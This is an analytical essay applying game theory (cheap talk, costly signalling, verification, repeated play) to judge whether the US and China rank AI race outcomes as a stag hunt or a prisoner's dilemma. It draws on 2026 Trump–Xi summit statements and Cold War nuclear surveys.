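*Arms Races and Negotiations*, by Baliga and Sjöström (2004), gives a reason to read tough talk the other way. In its model, two governments decide simultaneously whether to build new weapons. Building lowers a government's payoff by c, which includes political and moral costs and is known only to that government. Being the only one with the weapons brings a benefit of μ, and being the only one without them brings a loss of d. The payoffs are therefore R = 0 for mutual restraint, T = μ − c for building alone, P = −c when both build, and S = −d for restraint alone. A government with c below μ has prisoner's dilemma preferences, and one with c above μ has stag hunt preferences.

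Suppose that d is 2, μ is about 0.012, and c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only 1.2% of governments then have prisoner's dilemma preferences, but without talk every government builds. A chain of suspicion spreads from the 1.2% to the rest, as in Acharya and Ramsay's model, except that here each government is uncertain about the other's costs rather than a shared technology. For example, a government with a cost of 0.2 expects at least the 20% of rivals with lower costs to build. It would therefore lose at least 0.4 on average by holding back, which is twice what the weapons cost.

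Now let each government announce "Dove" or "Hawk" before it decides. Baliga and Sjöström's formulas give an equilibrium with three groups:

| Group | Share of governments | Cost of building | Message | What it then does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | 7.5% | below 0.075 | Dove | Builds |
| Fairly tough | 12.5% | 0.075 to 0.2 | Hawk | Holds back if the rival also said Hawk, otherwise builds |
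| Normal | 80% | above 0.2 | Dove | Holds back if the rival also said Dove, otherwise builds |

Normal governments say Dove because tough talk would draw them into more races. Very tough governments also say Dove, as Aumann would expect, because they want an unarmed rival. Fairly tough governments say Hawk because they care most about avoiding a mismatch, in which only one side builds. Saying Hawk makes the rival more likely to build, but it lets them know for certain what the rival will do. If both governments say Hawk, neither builds, because each has learned that the other is not tough enough to build regardless. If only one says Hawk, both build.

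These messages reduce arming because they separate the fairly tough governments from those that say Dove. Only 8.6% of the governments that say Dove will build. A normal government whose rival has said Dove loses about 0.17 in expected payoff from that risk, less than it would lose by building weapons. Neither side builds in 66% of pairs, compared with none when governments cannot talk. In another 12%, a very tough government builds against a normal one that believed its Dove message. Baliga and Sjöström show that some exploitation of this kind occurs in every equilibrium where talk prevents some arms races.

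In this equilibrium, every government with prisoner's dilemma preferences sounds conciliatory. A hawkish statement would therefore rule out those preferences, while a conciliatory one would raise their probability only from 1.2% to 1.3%. Baliga and Sjöström offer historical parallels. In 1935, Hitler signed a naval agreement that limited the German fleet to 35% of the British one, with no intention of respecting it. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it.

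There are good reasons not to apply this result mechanically. It depends on both governments understanding the odd convention that two hawkish statements lead to restraint. The game also has an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages and builds. If all the tougher governments said Hawk and all the others said Dove, a race would be certain. The equilibrium behind the result also requires governments that rank T first to be rare. With the numbers above, it disappears once they make up more than about 3.7% of the total, so an observer who gives the prisoner's dilemma a probability of one half cannot assume that Washington and Beijing are in this equilibrium. The result still supports the more modest conclusion that tough language is not clear evidence of a wish to exploit the rival.

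### When a statement deserves more weight

A government's promise reveals more if breaking it damages the government's reputation. Suppose a government that promises restraint, and then races against a rival that held back, loses L in reputation. Cheating now yields T − L. With either set of payoffs above, this falls below P once L exceeds 2, so a government that planned to race would rather its rival did not believe the promise. Farrell and Rabin similarly argue that a company's proposal to fix prices with another is credible if a company that cheats ends up sufficiently worse off than if the two had never colluded.

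Like the penalty for breaching a treaty, this price can also change the game. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an L greater than 1 is enough. A kept promise therefore doesn't show how the government ranks a lead that breaks no promise. (A statement with a real price is no longer cheap talk but a costly signal.)

The penalty for breaking a promise also depends on its wording. Observers can see when a government breaks a promise not to train models above a stated size, but not when it breaks a promise to develop AI responsibly. Domestic audiences can increase the penalty, because opponents will remind a leader of a specific public pledge. They can also make a statement less informative, since a leader may be talking to voters or legislators without considering what the rival will infer.

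Statements against the speaker's interest deserve the most weight. A country that is behind in a race and calls for restraint is asking its rival to give up more than it would, so it would probably make the same call whatever its ranking of outcomes. An offer from the country ahead to put equal limits on both countries would be more surprising, because a government that most wanted to keep its lead would have little reason to risk its rival accepting.

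### Boasts about winning

Boasts deserve the same scepticism as promises. A government that says "we are winning" is claiming to be ahead, and one that says "we will win" is at most saying what it will do in a race. Neither statement shows whether the government prefers a lead to mutual restraint. A president may boast to please voters, and an agency may warn that the rival is catching up because it wants a larger budget. Baliga and Sjöström list the reward for pleasing an important constituency among the private benefits of arming, so even a government that acts on its boasts may do so for reasons largely unrelated to its rival.

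Asia Times (2026) reported that before the September 2026 summit between President Trump and China's leader Xi Jinping, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Two months later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was probably "many years behind" in chips. Each claim made the speaker's own side look good, and a government with any of the three rankings could have made either.

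AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. This is more informative than a boast because it gives a reason for wanting the lead, which is protection. But a government with stag hunt payoffs and little trust would want the lead for that reason, and a government that wanted dominance would give the same reason in public.

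### What Trump and Xi said in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen in November. None of their reported statements committed either country to develop AI more slowly, so the statements were weaker than the promises players made in Manchester and Barcelona.

**Human control.** At the White House, Xi said that China and the United States both had the capability and responsibility to keep AI under human control. He added that the two should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other", according to a Chinese foreign ministry statement quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). A government that ranked mutual restraint first would say this, but so would one that wanted its rival to lower its guard. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) noted that looser American controls on chip exports were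 among Xi's main requests that week, and that talking about human control let Beijing present itself as the responsible party. China had also just founded an AI organisation with 29 countries, aimed at the developing world. After an earlier summit in May, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) judged that Xi's talk of strategic stability was partly meant to buy time and prevent new tariffs and export controls. Xi was therefore not speaking against China's interest, and hardly any government would say that AI should escape human control.

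**The dialogue and the incident channel.** The two governments held their first AI dialogue shortly before the September summit, when Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. On 26 September both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. Since both announced it, there is little doubt that they agreed. But a channel lets both countries avoid mistaking an accident for an attack without slowing their AI development. Governments in a prisoner's dilemma, or even in deadlock, would want that, and so might a government that wanted far stricter limits but expected its rival to refuse them.

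**Trump's refusals.** Two days before the White House talks, Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the talks, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China held the same position, and that the Justice Department was America's guardrail. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) said he argued for unfettered development to keep the country's edge. In Shenzhen he again opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

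These statements are the most interesting because Aumann's argument predicts that a government planning to race would sound conciliatory. By refusing, Trump gave up a chance to encourage Chinese restraint. The Barcelona results suggest that a refusal points to a prisoner's dilemma, while Baliga and Sjöström's model suggests the opposite. The most likely explanation may be that Trump was addressing Americans who dislike regulation and international bodies, while Bessent negotiated separately. Trump could also object to *global* rules and still accept a deal with China alone. If Trump meant his claim about China's position, it is evidence of how much he trusts China. Someone who believes that China does not want limits has a low q, and would race even with stag hunt preferences.

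The official accounts of that day do not help much. The Chinese account reports that Trump said AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate on it. The White House had not published its own account by the following morning. The reported words are better evidence of what Beijing wanted Trump to have said than of what Trump wants.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen on joint safety limits, but gave no details. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a vague message can still be informative if the speaker could have chosen a different vague message and sometimes would have. "Guardrails" barely meets that condition, because it can mean anything from a hotline to a cap on training. Neither government could prove that the other had broken such an agreement, so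 neither put its reputation at risk.

**Humans in military decisions.** On 20 November Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the trip's main achievements. The agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. In the account by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, carried in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. The account mentioned neither guardrails nor military decisions. In May, too, a White House fact sheet listed agreements on Iran and North Korea that Chinese statements did not affirm, as the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* noted.

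Bessent's wording also shifted within one interview, from "any military decisions" to "major" operations, which would be a much narrower rule. Even if both leaders agreed to the strict version, it would limit how armies use AI, not how fast laboratories develop it. Bessent himself described the agreement as having nothing to do with competition. A government that wants a lead in AI has no obvious wish to let software start a war, so it could accept the rule without giving up anything it values.

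The table puts rough numbers on these judgments. They are guesses for illustration, and a ratio above 1 favours the stag hunt.

| Statement | Chance of it from a stag hunt government | Chance of it from a prisoner's dilemma government | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi: AI must stay under human control | 95% | 90% | 1.06 |
| Both: dialogue and incident channel | 80% | 70% | 1.14 |
| Trump: leave AI "exactly where it is" | 50% | 70% | 0.71 |
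| United States: guardrails, without details | 60% | 50% | 1.20 |
| United States: humans in military decisions | 70% | 60% | 1.17 |

Starting at even odds and multiplying the ratios gives a 55% probability that China has stag hunt preferences and a 53% probability that the United States does. Even these small changes from even odds are probably too large, because multiplying treats the statements as independent, and most of them came from the same few people at the same two summits. Trump's refusal has the largest effect on the American figure, which would be 62% without it. The statements also do little to rule out deadlock, because a government that preferred mutual racing to mutual restraint could have made all of them.

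## Which observations would tell the two games apart?

Most official statements about AI are weak evidence because governments with either ranking would make them. Conduct is also weak evidence when a government distrusts its rival, because it would act the same way under either ranking. To tell the games apart, an observer needs a situation in which a stag hunt government and a prisoner's dilemma government would act differently, and some idea of what the government believed when it acted.

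### Allowing for what the government believed

An observation helps tell the two rankings apart only if it is more likely under one than the other, even after the observer allows for what the government might believe. Racing at 60% trust doesn't help, because a government with either ranking would race.

Suppose instead that the rival stops its largest training runs and lets inspectors confirm it. A government that finds this convincing might put the chance of the rival's restraint at 95%. With the stag hunt payoffs from the earlier examples (R = 6, T = 5, P = 3, S = 1), restraint is then worth 5.75 and racing 4.9, so the government should now choose restraint. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs (R = 6, T = 7, P = 5, S = 3), restraint is worth 5.85 and racing 6.9, so it should still race.

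The observer may not know whether the government was convinced, though. Say that a stag hunt government holds back 90% of the time if it was convinced and 20% of the time if it was not, while a prisoner's dilemma government holds back 5% of the time in either case, by accident. An observer who starts at even odds would reach these conclusions:

| Chance that the government was convinced | If it races, probability of a prisoner's dilemma | If it holds back, probability of a stag hunt |
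|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 84% |
| 50% | 68% | 92% |
| 90% | 85% | 94% |

If a government keeps racing after its rival has stopped, this is good evidence that it is an exploiter only if it believed the rival had stopped. In every row, restraint is strong evidence of a stag hunt, at least if the game is played only once.

### Seven tests

The table lists seven observations that could discriminate, with predictions for a single round.

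| Observation | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival verifiably holds back | Holds back | Races | Races | The government may not believe the evidence |
| Verification improves and the prize stays the same | Becomes readier to hold back | Changes course only if it now risks punishment | Races | Inspections also deter cheating and expose secrets |
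| One side offers to hold back if the other does | Makes or accepts the offer, and keeps to it | Accepts, then cheats if it can | Refuses any offer that would bind it | An offer costs little until the rival accepts it |
| The government has a secure lead | Slows down or offers equal limits | Extends its lead | Extends its lead | The government may not think its lead is secure |
| Cheating on an agreement would probably go unnoticed | Complies while it trusts the rival | Cheats | Cheats, if it signed at all | Outsiders miss most successful cheating |
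| New evidence shows that AI is more dangerous | Needs less trust to hold back | Races unless the danger outgrows the gain from speed | Races for longer still | The evidence may also make the prize look bigger |
| Officials deliberate in private | They fear that the rival will cheat | They hope to exploit the rival's restraint | They want to race even if the rival would stop | Officials argue for policies they already favour |

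Downs and colleagues named four sources of uncertainty that complicate cooperation in arms races, and all four affect these tests. A government may pretend to be convinced (strategic misrepresentation), misjudge what its rival is doing (imperfect intelligence), misread what it sees (problems of interpretation), or fail to control its own agencies and companies (problems of control).

### Better verification and conditional offers

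Better information about a rival can change the behavior of a stag hunt government but not of a prisoner's dilemma government. However, inspections are usually mutual, so a government that sees more of its rival also becomes easier to catch. If cheating raises its payoff by 1 and getting caught lowers it by 4, the prisoner's dilemma government stops wanting to cheat once the chance of detection exceeds 25%. Inspections may therefore make both kinds of government more cooperative.

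One-way improvements in monitoring make a cleaner test. Suppose a government acquires better satellites or a well-placed spy, while its rival can see no more than before. If the government eases off after learning that the rival is holding back, it probably lacked trust. If it eases off only when the rival can watch it too, fear of punishment is the likelier explanation. The test requires the value of a lead to stay the same. A technical advance that makes data centres easier to monitor may also make a lead more valuable, and an observer who saw no change in conduct would not know whether trust had failed to rise or the threshold for restraint had risen too.

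Conditional offers are better at ruling out deadlock than at telling a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* suggests that a government could escape a stag hunt by credibly committing to restraint on condition that its rival also commits. If the commitment is binding, the only possible outcomes are mutual restraint and mutual racing. A government with prisoner's dilemma preferences would therefore sign too, because it prefers mutual restraint, but one with deadlock preferences would not.

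The terms of an offer may reveal more than the fact that it was made. An escape clause that applies only if the rival cheats suits a stag hunt government, which would want to race in that case. A loophole that lets a government race while its rival complies is mainly useful to one that ranks T above R. Seeking such a loophole is not conclusive evidence of that ranking, since negotiators ask for loopholes they intend to trade away, and a government may want freedom to act against a third country.

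### A secure lead and new evidence of danger

A government that starts far ahead has less to fear from falling behind. Suppose a secure lead raises the stag hunt government's S from 1 to 2.5 and changes nothing else. Its trust threshold falls from two thirds to one third, so at 60% trust it now holds back. Raising the prisoner's dilemma government's S by the same amount, from 3 to 4.5, has no effect on its choice. Racing is therefore better evidence of a prisoner's dilemma when the government has a comfortable lead than when it is level or behind.

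Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, reaches a similar conclusion about power in general. A state's behavior at the peak of its power, when others could constrain it least, probably revealed its preferences. A rising state has reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever its preferences, because early aggression might provoke stronger states to stop its rise. Restraint by the country that is behind in AI is therefore weaker evidence of its preferences than the same restraint by the leader.

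However, few leads in AI are obviously secure. A government may fear that spies will steal its models, or that a third country will catch up while it waits. Its preferences may also change as the lead grows. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call this the "type shift" problem. Leaders leave office, those who stay may come to want different things, and a rival may suspect that overwhelming power would change anyone's aims. A government that slows down when it is a year ahead might not do so if a decisive advantage were within reach.

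New evidence of danger helps distinguish the two games only if it raises the governments' estimates of the cost modestly. In the RAND model, the gain from speed is 2 in both games, while the shared cost of acceleration is 3 in the stag hunt and 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. If an accident adds 1 to each government's estimate of that cost, the trust that the stag hunt government needs to hold back falls from 67% to 50%, so at 60% trust it stops racing. The prisoner's dilemma government only reaches the boundary between the two games and keeps racing. If the accident adds 3 instead, the prisoner's dilemma government acquires stag hunt preferences with a threshold of 50%, and both governments hold back. An observer who sees both stop after a disaster therefore cannot infer that both ranked mutual restraint first before it.

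A slowdown that costs a government part of its lead is more informative than extra spending on safety, which fits either ranking.

### Cheating and private records

A government that complies when it could cheat unseen chooses R over T, and that is almost exactly the choice that separates the two games. Suppose an agreement is in force, each government is sure that the other is complying, and getting caught lowers a government's payoff by 4. If the chance of detection is only 10%, cheating is worth 6.6 on average to the prisoner's dilemma government, compared with 6 for complying. Cheating is worth 4.6 on average to the stag hunt government, so it complies.

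Outsiders are also unlikely to see whether a government cheats in these conditions. Suppose they detect 10% of violations, and that a prisoner's dilemma government cheats 80% of the time and a stag hunt government 5% of the time, because it sometimes loses trust in its rival. Outsiders then catch 8% of prisoner's dilemma governments and 0.5% of stag hunt governments. If the two games were equally likely at the start, a discovered violation raises the probability of a prisoner's dilemma from 50% to 94%, but a clean record raises the probability of a stag hunt only to 52%. Even a discovered violation needs checking, since a company or a military laboratory may have cheated without national leaders' knowledge.

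The most useful private records would be those in which officials considered what to do if they were certain that the rival had stopped. A stag hunt government would say "We can't stop, because they won't", although an exploiter might say it too. "We should go on even if they stop" suggests that the government ranks T above R. If officials also rejected an enforceable agreement because they wanted the race itself, that would suggest deadlock.

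Such records have their own biases, since an official who wants a treaty may exaggerate how ready colleagues are to accept limits. Governments also choose which records to release and when, so an observer should check whether the people quoted made the decision.

### Signals that an exploiter would not send

A government that wants mutual restraint can try to create evidence of this by doing something that an exploiter would be unwilling to do. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways to do so. Leaders can sink costs by paying for something at the outset, such as mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by ensuring that they will suffer later if they break a commitment, for example by making a promise that voters will hold them to.

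*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) added two more kinds of signaling cost. Installment costs fall due in the future whatever the government does, like the upkeep of a military base. A government pays reducible costs at once but can partly recover them by keeping its word.

In 2023, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI. Its examples of tying hands include public commitments to test models and votes in international bodies, and its examples of sunk costs include licensing requirements for AI algorithms. A licensing rule may slow a country's own companies, but a government might adopt it to protect its citizens without considering its rival.

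A signal can tell the two games apart only if sending it reduces the government's payoff by more than an exploiter would gain from it and less than a stag hunt government would. Suppose that the rival is racing and will hold back only if it sees a signal. Without a signal, both sides race and the government gets P. With one, a stag hunt government can hold back too, so its payoff rises from 3 to 6, a gain of 3. An exploiter would send the signal and race anyway, raising its payoff from 5 to 7, a gain of 2. If sending the signal reduces the payoff by 2.5, only the stag hunt government would send it. If the reduction is 1, both would send it, and if it is 4, neither would.

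This result depends on the payoffs and on how the rival reacts:

| Case | Gain for the stag hunt government | Gain for the exploiter | Upfront costs that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payoffs above | 3 | 2 | 2 to 3 |
| The rival responds with restraint only 80% of the time | 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 to 2 |
| A lead is worth more to the exploiter (T = 9) | 3 | 4 | None |
| T = 9, with a penalty of 5 for racing after the promise | 3 | 1 | 1 to 3 |

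If the rival's response is uncertain, the signal is worth less to both governments, but its value falls more for the stag hunt government, which risks holding back alone. When the probability that the rival also holds back drops to two thirds, the stag hunt government's trust threshold, no signal cost can tell the two games apart.

When a lead is worth 9 to the exploiter, it will accept any signaling cost that the stag hunt government will accept. Only exploiters would send a signal that cost 3.5, and a rival that understood this would treat it as a warning. Patell and Guest think a decisive advantage from AI would create this problem. They use "restraint" to mean that the United States would not use such an advantage to destroy its adversaries, which is different from slowing development, but the same logic applies. A state that intends to exploit its advantage gains more from keeping its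 rivals calm than a state that does not, so it has at least as much reason to accept a sunk cost. Patell and Guest conclude that installment costs fail in the same way.

A penalty for breaking the promise works better because it falls only on a government that cheats. With a penalty of 5, an exploiter that valued a lead at 9 would get 4 from cheating and 6 from keeping its promise, which is 1 more than it would get from the race. Both kinds of government would therefore make the promise and keep it. If making the promise also reduced a government's payoff by 2, whether or not it kept the promise, only the stag hunt government would gain enough to make it, and this would show which one preferred a lead. A deadlock government, with a payoff of 4 for mutual restraint and 5 for the race, would not make the promise even without that reduction.

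Some acts hurt exploiters more from the start. Suppose a government hands over a reserve of chips whose main use is a sudden sprint. A stag hunt government might lose 1 because it gives up some protection, while an exploiter might lose 5 because it gives up the means to get ahead. Even when a lead is worth 9, the stag hunt government gains 2 overall and the exploiter loses 1 overall. A government therefore sends the best signal by giving up something that is useful for exploiting a rival but for little else. A large donation to an international safety institute is a poor signal by this standard, because an exploiter can afford it as easily as a stag hunt government can.

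Governments have trouble creating penalties that apply only to cheats. Yoder argues that voters, especially hawkish ones, are more likely to punish a leader for backing down from a threat than for breaking a conciliatory promise to an adversary. He cites experiments in which penalties for broken assurances were weaker than those for broken threats, or absent. However, a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, which Patell and Guest cite, found that such penalties can make assurances credible. Military restraint also weakens a state against third countries, so even a sincere government may decline to use it as a signal.

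Patell and Guest add that a country with a decisive lead might no longer fear anyone's disapproval. They consider reducible costs more promising, such as assets that the United States would place in escrow and get back only if it honoured its commitment. Quek's experiments give this some support, because reducible costs were the only kind that improved credibility even when they were low. But the escrow account would have to hold more than the state expected to gain by breaking its commitment, which could be impossible if it stood to gain dominance over other states.

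### Building trust in small steps

A signal can also be a smaller version of the main decision. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled a two-round game between governments that may each have stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma preferences. In the first round, they decide whether to cooperate on something less important. Each sees what the other did, revises its trust, and then makes the main decision in the second round.

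With the payoffs above, let t be the probability each government assigns to its rival having stag hunt preferences, and let α be the importance of the first round relative to the second. Suppose stag hunt governments hold back in the first round and exploiters race, so each government's first move reveals its type. Would either type want to deviate?

If a stag hunt government faces another like it, holding back in the first round gains it α immediately and 3 later, because both then hold back in the main round instead of racing. If the rival is an exploiter, holding back loses 2α. Holding back is therefore worthwhile when t(α + 3) > 2α(1 − t).

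An exploiter that holds back to fool a stag hunt government gives up α in the first round but gains 2 in the second. Against another exploiter, it loses 2α in the first round and gains nothing in the second. An exploiter therefore prefers to race in the first round when α(2 − t) is greater than 2t.

| Probability that the rival has stag hunt preferences | An exploiter races if α is above | A stag hunt government holds back if α is below |
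|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 3.00 |

At 20% initial trust, the first step should be between about a fifth and two fifths as important as the main decision. An exploiter will sacrifice a less important step to win trust, and a stag hunt government will not risk a more important one. Kydd concluded that a suitable first step always exists, however low the initial trust, because when they cooperate, exploiters give up something that stag hunt governments do not.

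In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested this model on 321 people at Purdue University, almost all undergraduates. A computer gave each player stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma payoffs and told both players the chance (one third, one half or two thirds) that the other had stag hunt payoffs. The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second.

The results supported the direction of Kydd's predictions. Two stag hunt players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first round had intermediate stakes. In the first round, stag hunt players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. If about half of all players had stag hunt payoffs, they were less than 1.5 times as likely as other players to cooperate at the lowest stakes and about 5.7 times as likely at the highest.

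But trust was harder to build than in the model. When players had a one-third chance of facing a stag hunt opponent, pairs of stag hunt players failed to reach mutual cooperation 60% to 80% of the time, even after a first round with intermediate stakes. Many sincere players were too cautious to take the first step, and others still had doubts after the opponent cooperated. A government's refusal to take a promising first step therefore does not prove that it wants to exploit its rival.

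Yoder and Haynes also point out that Acharya and Ramsay's model, in which slight uncertainty makes every country defect, allows countries to communicate only through messages that don't affect their payoffs. The model does not rule out building trust through actions that lower a country's own payoff.

For AI, a first step with intermediate stakes might be a joint limit on training runs for a few months. A hotline is too small a step, because an exploiter loses almost nothing by agreeing to it. Governments would also struggle to judge the stakes. A three-month pause might be a small sacrifice if progress was slow, but a large one if one side was about to automate its own AI research. Yoder adds that a rival may not know what a concession means. A government that limits consumer chatbots but keeps building military systems has shown restraint only on something its rival may care little about.

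### Why a government might refuse inspection

A government that refuses inspections may only have something to protect, so its refusal doesn't prove that it wants to cheat. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) identify monitoring as the main obstacle to agreements limiting weapons, which are rare even though arming is expensive for everyone. Monitoring has to make a state's arming transparent enough to show that it is complying, without revealing so much that it threatens the state's security.

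Let v be the harm a government suffers when inspectors expose its secrets, and suppose that any agreement requires inspections that make cheating impossible. The stag hunt government gets 6 − v from an agreement and 3 from a race, so it refuses the agreement if v is greater than 3. The prisoner's dilemma government also gets 6 − v from an agreement but gets 5 from a race, so it refuses if v is greater than 1.

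| | Harm from inspection (v) | Payoff under an inspected agreement | Payoff from a race | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3 | Refuses |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5 | Accepts |

The stag hunt government refuses inspection because inspectors would learn where its weaknesses are, while the prisoner's dilemma government accepts it because it has little to hide and no other way to get its rival to hold back. An observer who took refusal as a sign of bad intentions would therefore misjudge both governments.

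A better test is to make inspection less intrusive. If a new method reduced v from 3.5 to 0.5, the stag hunt government above would accept. A government that kept refusing might prefer the race itself, or it might hope that its rival would hold back without inspections. The rival can remove that hope by refusing to sign an uninspected agreement.

Secrecy matters a great deal in AI because what inspectors learn can help a rival build the same system. Patell and Guest write that a country would need to prove two claims about dangerous AI, that its known systems lack the forbidden abilities or would refuse to use them and that it has no secret systems. Proving the second might require tracking large numbers of chips throughout the country. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with nuclear arms control, where experts can check physical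 measurements against objective standards. AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful behavior before it happens.

*The Manhattan Trap* is more optimistic about verification. It argues that a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would be separate from the wider economy, and that verification has worked under these conditions before. That may be true of a separate military project, but it is harder to believe of a company that trains its most advanced models in the same data centres it uses to serve customers. The more a project overlaps with ordinary business, the less an observer can infer from a refusal to allow inspections.

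Uncertainty caused by a change of leaders or by social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible, according to the New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). So if two governments signed an AI agreement shortly after one of them changed leaders, the change of leaders might explain the timing even if neither government had altered how it ranked the outcomes.

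### What repeated play hides

All these predictions concern a single round. If governments expect to meet again, a government with prisoner's dilemma payoffs may hold back to keep its rival's cooperation.

Suppose that two governments with prisoner's dilemma payoffs each hold back as long as the other does, and race forever once either has raced. A government that keeps holding back gets 6 in every round. If it races first, it gets 7 in that round and 5 in every later round, so it gains 1 now and loses 1 in each round after that. If it values each round at δ times the one before, the later losses add up to δ/(1 − δ). This is at least 1 when δ is at least 1/2, so a government that gives the next round at least half the weight of the present one has no reason to race first. This result requires the number of rounds to be uncertain or unlimited. If both sides know which round is the last, they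 will race in it, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start.

Patient governments of this kind can pass even the best test. Suppose, as in the first example, that there is a 90% chance that the government was convinced of its rival's restraint, but that half of convinced prisoner's dilemma governments now hold back to preserve that restraint. If the government holds back, the probability of a stag hunt is then about 65% instead of 94%. The observer has learned that cooperation is attainable, which may be all a negotiator needs to know, but not whether the government would race if its rival could no longer punish it.

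A decisive AI breakthrough could create that situation. Fearon notes in his later work on arms races that the threat of retaliation loses its force if a state that cheats can use its new weapons to conquer or coerce the victim. He suggests arms control may have more to do with revealing which states are greedy, or with monitoring that makes a sudden breakout harder to hide.

Abraham and colleagues include a similar limit in their repeated model, where the arrival of AGI ends the game. In one version, any acceleration leads to permanent mutual acceleration. If we use the prisoner's dilemma payoffs and ignore the profits from lesser systems, holding back is worth 6 in this version. Accelerating is worth 7 if AGI arrives before the rival can respond and 5 if it arrives later. Holding back is therefore better only if the chance of AGI arriving before the rival can respond is below 50%.

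The threat of retaliation therefore depends heavily on how long the rival takes to notice and respond. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the threat still works when the response takes six years, but not when it takes seven. If the chance is 10% each month, the limits are six and seven months. Profits from lesser systems can help sustain restraint if both countries earn more from a steady pace than from a race, but these profits matter less as AGI gets closer.

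As a breakthrough approaches, patience becomes a less likely explanation for restraint, so a government that still holds back is more likely to have stag hunt preferences. Racing is less informative, because a stag hunt government may race too. It knows that an exploiter has less and less reason to keep cooperating, so it will race unless it thinks the chance that its rival shares its preferences is above two thirds.

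## What did earlier arms races reveal about the rivals' preferences?

The best tests are cases where one rival actually held back or where officials were willing to say how they ranked the outcomes. The nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union includes a few examples of both.

### Asking politicians to rank the outcomes

Game theorists usually described the nuclear race as a prisoner's dilemma. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, compared this description with survey answers from the US Senate and from stand-ins for Soviet political elites, and with both governments' public declarations. The answers instead fitted what Plous called a "perceptual dilemma", in which each side preferred mutual nuclear disarmament to every other outcome but believed that the other side most wanted to be the only one armed.

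Suppose that A and B both have stag hunt preferences, and each is certain that the other has prisoner's dilemma preferences:

| | A's preferences | B's preferences | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| As A sees it | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Mutual racing |
| As B sees it | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Mutual racing |
| In fact | Stag hunt | Stag hunt | Mutual racing or mutual restraint |

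Both governments race, and each takes the other's racing as confirmation of what it already believed about the other's aims. This is a stag hunt in which trust is low because each government is wrong about what the other wants. Evidence about the rival's aims could therefore help even if the rival's conduct had not changed.

Plous also wrote that neither side's view of the payoffs matched the true value of the outcomes. If that is right, a government can misjudge what a lead would be worth to itself, as well as what its rival wants.

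### How much the answers are worth

A senator who would rather see only the Soviet Union disarm may not say so on a questionnaire, because mutual disarmament is a more respectable thing to want. Suppose a senator is equally likely to hold either preference, and 95% of those who sincerely prefer mutual disarmament say that they do. A senator who gives that answer is then 83% likely to be sincere if 20% of those who would prefer an advantage also give it, but only 54% likely if 80% of them do.

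This objection applies less to the other half of the finding, because the senators had no obvious need to flatter themselves when they described Soviet aims. If they believed that Moscow wanted an advantage, their trust was low, and low trust is enough to explain American arming whichever outcome they preferred. The survey is therefore better evidence of mistrust than of stag hunt preferences.

The use of stand-ins for Soviet leaders is a bigger weakness. Stand-ins can report only their beliefs about the leaders' ranking, and such beliefs may have been what the two sides were getting wrong. By the spring of 1988 researchers were able to ask 120 Soviet specialists in international relations, including diplomats, about 170 questions, but even they did not decide how many missiles to build. Public declarations cannot fill the gap, because cheap talk is weak evidence. The Senate did not decide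 American policy alone either. *The Nuclear Arms Race and the Psychology of Power* (Frank, 1986) put more weight on leaders' drive for power and on the constituencies that benefit from weapons, and neither would necessarily show up in a senator's rating of disarmament.

An Australian follow-up study surveyed federal parliamentarians, a chamber of commerce, army groups and peace groups. Respondents more often saw the superpowers as in a prisoner's dilemma than in a perceptual dilemma, and often thought both nations were aggressive. This does not refute Plous, because Australians could have misjudged both superpowers' aims, just as Americans and Soviets could have misjudged each other's.

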